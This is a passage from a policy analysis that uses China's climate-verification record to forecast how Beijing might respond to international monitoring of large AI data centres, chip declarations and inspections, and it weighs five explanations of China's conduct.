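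- Operations per second: 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>
- Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations: 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

If the agreement also limited what the chips could be used for, the inspectors would need something like the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe. It works in chip-hours, one chip-hour being an hour's work by one chip. Suppose the inspectors confirm that 20.6 million chip-hours at this data centre went on permitted work over 90 days:

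- Chip-hours available: 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million
- Unexplained: 21.6 − 20.6 = 1 million
- Needed for 10<sup>26</sup> operations: about 69 million

The unexplained hours come to less than 2 per cent of what a training run of that size would take. The operator could therefore show, without explaining every hour, that the data centre had not carried out such a run in those 90 days. But this depends on how efficient the chips are assumed to be, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this kind of argument is hard to make convincingly.

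The table sets the rule beside the climate review that China went through in 2025 and 2026.

| Question | Climate review of China | Rule for large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | Chinese agencies | Data centre operators, with counts by inspectors |
| Who examines the result? | Foreign experts, then other governments | Undecided: an international agency, or the two governments |
| Where? | In Bonn | Inside the data centre |
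| What may they ask? | Whether the report follows the rules and how far China has got with its own targets | How many chips there are and whether they have moved, and in a stricter version what they compute |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Publicity and recommendations | Undecided: Belfield suggests losing access to imported chips |

Even the milder version would require a visit by foreign experts, which China avoided in the climate review. It is closer to the inspections China accepts at declared chemical plants than to anything in the Paris Agreement. The stricter version goes beyond those inspections too, because it would require inspectors to examine a company's most valuable software, which chemical inspectors do not need to do.

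The last row could matter as much to Beijing as the visits. Belfield would allow imports of advanced chips only for countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified, building this system on existing export controls. He also proposes that the United States and its allies develop the most advanced AI together and leave agreements with adversaries until the last stage. China could reasonably see this as a plan to preserve the American lead. Scher and Thiergart examine a very different bargain, in which two rivals check each other, though it would need the same cameras and counts.

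China might also gain from verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could check how buyers used exported chips, it could replace broad bans with narrower limits, and American companies could sell more. China would find this less appealing if it no longer wanted the chips.

### The H20 dispute

Beijing's clearest response to chip tracking came on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

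The regulator gave two reasons for its suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and American experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The announcement included no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. To catch smuggling into China, it proposed requiring exporters to build location verification into controlled chips and to tell the US Commerce Department if chips turned up somewhere they should not be. The Commerce Department would have learned where chips in other countries were, but the bill gave China no information about chips in the United States.

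The summons is therefore good evidence that China objects to secret or one-sided tracking by the United States, but much weaker evidence that it would object to a treaty under which both countries declared their chips and both inspected the equipment used to check them. The regulator's concern about remote shutdown would still apply to a treaty that put devices on or beside Chinese chips, because a device that can report on a chip might also be able to disable it. Baker and colleagues share some of this concern. They want both sides to vet the monitoring equipment and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement. A visit to count chips would not raise the problem of remote shutdown.

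China may also have had a commercial motive for the summons. It wanted its companies to rely less on American suppliers, and doubts about the H20's security gave them a reason to buy Chinese chips.

### What has Beijing proposed?

Five days before the summons, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The plan supports testing AI systems for risks, sharing information about threats and giving the United Nations a leading role. It lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. It mostly treats data centres and computing power as things for countries to build and share. It does not propose that foreigners count chips or visit data centres.

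Official statements in 2026 were similar. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He repeated that the United Nations should have the central role and said the talks rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

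In November a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Zeng (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to drawing ideological lines in AI or forming closed and exclusive groups. A verification agency run by the United States and its allies would face the same objection. An agency under the United Nations would avoid that objection, but neither official said that China would let such an agency verify anything.

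On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which affects Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They objected to a limit on what China could use, which is a different complaint from the one about tracking.

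Chinese officials have objected to export limits, exclusive groups and hidden functions in American chips, but they have said little about a mutual treaty. They have not offered to open Chinese data centres to inspection, nor have they publicly rejected a treaty that would open American ones as well.

### Talks with Washington

China and the United States agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

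The first session took place in the United States that September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

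The incident channel is reporting without verification. If a Chinese AI system attacked a foreign hospital by accident, China would decide whether to tell Washington and how much to say. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. In mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

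On 10 November, Bessent described a slightly wider agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Sharing a test method does not let either side confirm that the other has used it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither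 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because a count of chips cannot show who made a military decision.

The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the exchange due by November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the agreed date for the exchange. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. None of the two governments' public descriptions of the dialogue, before or after Shenzhen, mentions chip declarations, inspections or any other way of checking what the other side reports.

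Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

### What do scholars in China say?

Some Chinese scientists have gone well beyond their government's position. In September 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua University, joined Western colleagues in Venice in signing the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. It called for research into verification methods that protect private information. The signatories hoped these methods would first let governments check developers' safety claims, and might later let governments check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

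The statement shows that verification is an acceptable subject for leading scientists in China. It does not commit the Chinese government to anything. The signatories asked for research into how countries could check one another rather than for inspections to begin.

Scholars who comment on the talks with Washington have been more cautious. Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua, suggested in May 2026 that the two governments should discuss advanced chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere of the AI dialogue. That makes diplomatic sense, but compute monitoring would be hard to negotiate without discussing chips. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said after the Shenzhen meeting that Washington needed to deal with the harm done by its latest chip restrictions.

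Writing for Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue's next topic instead be what developers must do before releasing an AI system. The two countries could agree on such duties without disclosing how many chips they have. Verifying that developers had complied would be harder, because someone would have to confirm that the system they tested was the one they released.

### Has the United States offered to open its own data centres?

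The American government has not publicly offered to let Chinese or international inspectors into data centres in the United States. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that "we have to watch it".

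The American position on compute monitoring is weaker than its position on climate was in Copenhagen. In 2009 the United States asked China to accept international review of its climate reports, and American reports were already reviewed this way. The United States cannot now point to any foreign inspection of its data centres, and its lawmakers' proposal for tracking chips applied to exports. China has not yet had to decide whether to let inspectors in on the same terms as the United States.

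## Which explanation fits China's record, and what does each predict for compute monitoring?

Any forecast of how China would respond to a request for compute monitoring depends on why it acted as it did on climate. Its motives are hard to establish. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, pointed out after Copenhagen that rich countries could follow the debate in the US Congress and make allowances for Obama, but could not see how decisions were made in Beijing.

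Researchers and commentators have offered five main explanations for China's record. China may defend sovereignty as a principle. It may have wanted to hide weak statistics. It may have feared that verified figures would become binding limits. It may have been bargaining with the United States and trying to avoid blame. Or it may accept rules that demand little of it. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about compute monitoring.

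### Sovereignty as a principle

According to Hultman, China and India objected to foreign monitoring on grounds of sovereignty and also called it an insult to their own regulators. He thought such monitoring reminded people in both countries of an unequal relationship they wanted to leave behind. The Nation's *Climate Clash in Cancún* describes a suspicion in Beijing that the Americans wanted inspections to destabilise the Chinese government.

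The United States asked for little, which makes it more plausible that China objected on principle. In Dialogue Earth's *Sino-American Entanglement/Misunderstanding over MRV*, Senator John Kerry says that the United States would not send anyone to China to inspect and wanted only "information exchange and sharing". If that was all China was refusing, it was probably objecting to the idea that foreigners were entitled to check. But neither side had defined what the oversight would involve, so Chinese officials may have expected something more intrusive than Kerry described.

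China has admitted chemical weapons inspectors since the late 1990s, so it does not refuse foreign inspectors on principle in every field. At the average rate of 18 civilian inspections a year, it had received more than 200 by the Copenhagen conference.

Narrower versions of the argument hold up better. Stalley (2013), in *Principled Strategy*, argues that China cares about fairness between rich and poor countries. China used the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to justify opposing emission limits, but it also believed in the principle and sometimes followed it against its own economic interests. Stalley complains that other scholars attribute too much to interests and power.

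Van Schaik, Dams and Pauw argue in *A Matter of principle* (2025) that China is defending its status as a developing country and its right to classify itself. They expect China to keep the status but perhaps give up some of the benefits. Their main example is Premier Li Qiang's announcement in September 2025 that China would seek no new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations.

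The Katowice outcome fits this explanation well, since China accepted common rules there but kept the right to judge its own capacity. China's first report under those rules fits less well, because China also kept the benefits by using flexibility on at least four rules.

### Weak statistics

Lee takes his argument about unreliable figures further in *China Fears Climate Change Openness*, where he says Beijing saw verification as "the thin end of the wedge". Foreign teams would have seen how little control the central government had over 45 million local officials and some 120,000 state-controlled companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise called China "notorious for manipulating official statistics".

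The timing of China's change gives this some support. China accepted common rules three years after its statistics bureau corrected the coal figures, by which time foreign experts would have found less to embarrass it.

The main problem with this explanation is that India refused verification too. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the United States was not particularly worried about Indian figures, because a democratic government and a free press made misrepresentation unlikely. Keeping foreigners out would also have hidden little, since Guan and colleagues found the gap of more than a billion tonnes in tables that China had published.

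Weak control over the provinces could even give Beijing a reason to accept outside obligations. Zhang (2016), in *Are China's climate commitments in a post-Paris agreement sufficiently ambitious?*, writes that Beijing has had great difficulty getting local governments to save energy and cut pollution. An international commitment lets it press them by invoking a national promise. Zhang was writing about emission targets rather than foreign reviewers, but a reporting deadline could similarly help Beijing extract data from provinces. Weak statistics could explain either refusal or consent, so they are a poor basis for a forecast on their own.

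### Fear that verified figures would become limits

Cao wrote after Copenhagen that China did not want any wording that might lead to a cap on its emissions. Delman's *China's "Radicalism at the Center"* (2010) says that China was not prepared to give up its "space for emissions". Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities* lists avoiding all legally binding commitments as one of China's three goals at the conference. Eco-Business' *China climate goal faces test of trust* reports that when China announced its carbon intensity target in November 2009, it presented the target as domestic policy and kept it out of any international pact.

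This explanation accounts for the turning points better than the others, because China accepted common review only after the Paris Agreement let each country choose its own target.

A limit had also become less threatening. Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued that China's future growth had to come mainly from services and domestic consumption, which produce much less carbon. *China in Copenhagen* (2012), an article in The China Quarterly, suggests that this change had begun earlier. It finds that China's interests and domestic policies had already shifted before the Copenhagen conference, but that its leaders hesitated to change their negotiating position to match.

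Fear of limits also explains why the 2024 report contained no projections. Zhang predicted in 2016 that China was "most unlikely" to reveal the level at which its emissions would peak.

The period between Paris and Katowice is harder to explain. China's resistance should have faded once the threat of an imposed limit had gone, but China argued for a divided system until late in the Katowice conference. Even in Paris, according to Zhang, others accused China of trying to weaken the common reporting system. China and other developing countries replied that governments should put the system agreed in Cancún into operation before replacing it. This was a fair point, as no foreign team had yet analysed a Chinese report.

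China may still have worried about later rounds, because it wanted any updating of pledges to be voluntary and other governments could use a verified record to demand more. But this worry doesn't explain why China avoided a visit in 2025, since a week of meetings with its statisticians could not have tightened its target.

### Bargaining and blame

According to Brookings, China also wanted to escape criticism if the 2009 conference failed. China's conduct in the last two days fits that goal. It softened its position on the day Clinton made the $100 billion offer, and Ramesh recalls the four BASIC leaders agreeing that nobody should be able to blame them.

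It is less clear whether China had planned the concession. Brookings asks whether Wen exceeded his authority, given the open dissent from his delegation. The journalist Jonathan Fenby, quoted by Inside Story, thought the Communist Party's top leaders would have approved China's position in advance and that Wen could not have departed from it. If Fenby is right, China had a fallback ready while its officials were publicly ruling out outside scrutiny. China could likewise be saving a position on compute monitoring for negotiations while staying silent in public.

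China continued to trade concessions in Paris. Zhang lists its gains, including the survival of differentiated responsibilities and a roadmap towards the $100 billion. In return, China made concessions on transparency and the 1.5-degree goal.

Bargains also depend on what each side can deliver. Christoff (2010), in *Cold Climate in Copenhagen*, stresses that domestic institutions constrained both China and the United States. Domestic institutions would also constrain an AI agreement that needed approval from Congress.

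Bargaining with Washington cannot explain what China did after the United States decided to leave the Paris Agreement. China accepted the Katowice rules after the Trump administration had announced its withdrawal, and went through its review during a second US withdrawal. Fear of blame can better explain this, because Europeans, small island states and many poor countries were still watching.

### Rules mild enough to cost little

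Delman argues that the Copenhagen Accord suited the five countries that drafted it because they "did not have to budge on their core national interests". Carnegie Endowment (2009) described the accord's verification as "based largely on self-monitoring". Zhang writes that China and the United States both preferred such soft arrangements to the legally binding treaty the European Union wanted.

Most of China's conduct since then fits this explanation, because China has usually done what the rules require and no more. But anyone can call a rule mild after China has accepted it, so a fair test needs an estimate of the burden beforehand. Two cases then count against the explanation. China avoided a climate visit that would have been a small burden, and it accepts chemical inspections that are frequent and disruptive.

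None of the five explanations covers the whole record. Fear of limits best explains when China changed its position, and the narrower kind of sovereignty best explains what it insisted on keeping. Blame helps explain the last-minute concessions. The mild-rules explanation describes China's behaviour well but explains less of it, and weak statistics probably mattered more in 2009 than they do now.

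### What would China do if asked?

The table shows what each explanation, on its own, predicts China would do. The entries are inferences from the climate record, because the scholars were not writing about chips.

| Measure | Sovereignty | Weak statistics | Fear of limits | Bargaining and blame | Mild rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | Yes, on equal terms | Only after its own count | Yes, if no cap will follow | Yes, if the United States does too | Yes, if the rules are loose |
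| Share supplier records | Only from a registry it runs | Not until it has found the gaps | No, they could become a basis for quotas | In return for easier access to chips | Totals only |
| Let chips report their location | Not to a foreign agency | Not until it has traced smuggled chips | Yes, if this leads to no limit on use | If American chips report too | If optional |
| Admit inspectors to count chips | Only if others must as well | After its own inspections | Only if the count cannot become a quota | As a late concession | No |
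| Allow checks on what chips compute | Only with jointly controlled equipment | Perhaps, since operators have the records | No, they would enforce a limit on training | Only for a large reward | No |

Satellite images are missing because other countries can take them without China's permission. China could still object to their use as evidence, as it did in the test-ban negotiations.

### Where the predictions agree

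Under all five explanations, China would declare its own data centres before it let anyone examine them. Declaring leaves Beijing in charge and gives it time to find errors. It can also be a concession that gives up little. China followed this order on climate, agreeing at Copenhagen to regular reports while the arrangements for examining them remained vague.

China would also resist visits under each explanation, although for different reasons. Visits challenge its authority over its own territory, risk exposing mistakes, impose burdens and are a valuable concession to hold back. If China refuses a visit to a data centre, the refusal will therefore be weak evidence of its motive.

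The same goes for a demand for developing-country allowances. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies notes that China has long sought flexibility for developing countries on monitoring, reporting and verification. Allowances would protect China's status, give its officials more time and leave its AI industry room to catch up. But van Schaik and colleagues' reading suggests that China might settle for the developing-country label alone, which would be much easier for Washington to accept.

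A delay that does little harm in climate reporting could ruin compute monitoring. Flexibility lets a country's latest inventory be three years old. Take the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, which needs about 290 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

3 × 365 ÷ 290 = 3.8

The data centre could finish three training runs of that size, and most of a fourth, before a three-year-old declaration was due.

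### Where they part

The explanations differ most on what would change China's mind. If sovereignty matters most, it is crucial who the inspectors are. Huan (2015), in *China's Participation in Global Climate Governance*, says China wants climate talks under the United Nations rather than the West, and that any change in its policy must be "voluntary and autonomous". China would then be more likely to accept strict inspections by a UN agency than light ones by the United States and its allies. If China was bargaining, who inspects would matter less than what Washington offered in return.

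If fear of limits explains China's record, however, the purpose of monitoring would matter even at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China begin by tracking AI development and sharing information. Later stages would add verified limits, including a ban on training above a set threshold and monitoring of chip production.

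If China feared limits, it would have reason to reject even the first stage, since the plan includes the later ones. If it cared only about immediate burdens, it would accept the early stages and stall when inspections began. Separate agreements might therefore succeed where a single plan failed, but China would probably still suspect that a chip count was a step towards a cap.

### How compute differs from climate

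Data centres hold AI developers' most valuable secrets, whereas a country loses little by publishing how much coal it burns, except at a few sensitive sites.

China also has military secrets to protect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. These concerns make China less likely to accept checks on what its chips compute, but they matter less for a declaration that gives only the number of chips at each site.

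Agreement on compute monitoring could be easier because few countries matter. Hultman noted that climate negotiators were dealing with 192 countries, whereas Cold War arms control mainly involved two. If China and the United States inspected each other, China would get valuable information about the United States in return, whereas foreign climate reviewers gave it little information about its rivals.

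But a deal between two countries would remove the pressure that poorer countries put on China in Copenhagen. The United States may not ask China to join. Belfield thinks an international AI agency is more likely to start with American allies and without China.

One hidden violation could do far more harm than a similar error in an emissions report. Three per cent of China's net emissions in 2021 was about 390 million tonnes, but missing that amount for a year would hardly affect the world's temperature. If China had 900,000 advanced chips and hid 3 per cent of them, the 27,000 hidden chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a few months:

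290 × 10,000 ÷ 27,000 = 107 days

Scher and Thiergart see a substantial risk that some countries would break an agreement for strategic advantage. The United States would therefore demand stricter checks than the climate rules contain, and China would be less likely to accept them. But China would also want to know whether the United States was cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by restraining its AI alone, which gives both governments a reason to want verification once they want limits.

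American chip controls mostly discourage China from accepting compute monitoring. In the climate talks, rich countries promised developing ones technology and money. On AI, the United States is restricting China's access to technology, and any record of Chinese chips might help it tighten those restrictions. This could change if Washington offered to relax the controls in exchange for verification.

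Large data centres are easier to see from outside than carbon dioxide emissions. This makes declaring them more acceptable to China, which would give away less by declaring a building that satellites have already photographed. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other national technical means.

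China once argued that such tools favoured the few countries that had good ones, but it now has capable satellites of its own. Still, satellites help much more with finding data centres than with checking what they compute.

Together, these differences make a declaration somewhat more likely than the climate record suggests, and checks on computation much less likely. Visits are harder to predict, because a mutual arrangement would give China more reason to accept them than the climate review did, but China would also have more to hide.

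### How long might it take?

China took nine years to go from Copenhagen to the common rules adopted in Katowice, and fifteen to submit its first report under them. If compute monitoring followed the same timetable from November 2026, common rules would arrive in 2035 and the first Chinese report in 2041. Belfield's estimate of the largest possible training run extends only to 2030.

China did not cause all of that delay, since nine of the fifteen years followed a timetable that all the governments had accepted. Governments took six years to agree on the Paris Agreement, then gave themselves three years to write the detailed rules and six more to prepare the first reports, and China met that deadline.

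The time has varied widely across other treaties. China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four years after signing it, but its test-ban stations only began sending data to Vienna 17 years after it signed the test-ban treaty. An agreement between two governments should take less time because it would not need the consent of nearly 200, but finishing the technology may still take a few years.

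Huan was realistic about the pace. He wrote that the question was when China would join a system of measurement, reporting and verification. He thought most of Chinese society needed "a much longer time" to absorb the lesson of Copenhagen, and he expected no dramatic change between 2012 and 2020. China accepted the common rules in 2018.

A crisis might make countries cooperate sooner. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to deep and relatively quick cooperation. But they also note that the American and Chinese governments have both backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

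Delay could also do more harm in compute monitoring than in climate verification. Climate change builds up slowly, so rules that arrive late can still improve emissions figures for decades, but compute monitoring that starts after a dangerous system is already running may be too late to prevent harm. Even if China eventually accepted compute monitoring, taking as long as it did on climate would be a serious problem.

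### Is climate the wrong precedent?

A sceptic could say that the climate record reveals almost nothing about inspections, because no foreign review team has visited China. Climate reviews also cover information that most governments already publish, and errors in it cause no immediate danger, whereas compute monitoring concerns a technology that Beijing and Washington both see as a source of national power. On this view, arms control would be a much better guide. China accepts strict inspections of its chemical plants but refuses to discuss verified limits on its nuclear arsenal.

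The best reply is that the climate record shows how China uses the choices an agreement gives it. China did what was compulsory and declined the optional visit. It also chooses which civilian nuclear facilities to offer for inspection. It would probably decline an optional visit to a data centre too. The sensitivity of AI strengthens this forecast, because China declined a climate visit even though it had less to protect.

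This reply works for rules that China has already accepted. It is much weaker for predicting which rules China would sign, because that depends on what other countries offer and what China would lose by staying out. China's record doesn't show whether it would have accepted inspections or stayed out of the climate agreement if the agreement had made them compulsory and included trade restrictions, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

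### What would separate the explanations?

Some evidence could come from climate itself:

- **China's second climate report, due by 31 December 2026.** A projection that showed when emissions would peak and at what level would count against fear of limits. An inventory for 2024, a year earlier than flexibility requires, would suggest that China's statistical problems were real and that it was solving them.
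- **The next expert review.** If China accepted a visit it could have refused, both sovereignty and mild rules would become less convincing.
- **The review of the transparency rules, due by 2028.** China might give up some flexibility while continuing to call itself a developing country. That would support van Schaik and colleagues.

Evidence from AI would be more direct, but depends on governments making proposals they have not yet made:

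- **An American offer of mutual visits.** Acceptance would favour bargaining, especially if China had refused one-sided visits shortly before. Refusal would point to sovereignty or to secrets that no climate explanation covers.
- **Two versions of a declaration, one with a limit on training and one without.** If China accepted only the version without a limit, that would be strong evidence that it feared verified figures would become caps.
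- **Inspectors from a UN agency.** If China admitted them to data centres but refused the same inspections by American allies, sovereignty would be the best explanation.
- **A national chip count by Beijing before it agreed to declare anything.** This would fit weak statistics, although a careful government might do it anyway.
- **Easier access to American chips.** If China became more willing to share supplier records soon afterwards, it was probably bargaining.

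The Straits Times reports that Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. A proposal there that both countries declare their largest data centres would be the easiest of these tests to arrange. If China accepted, that would fit all five explanations, so we would learn more from the conditions it set than from the acceptance.
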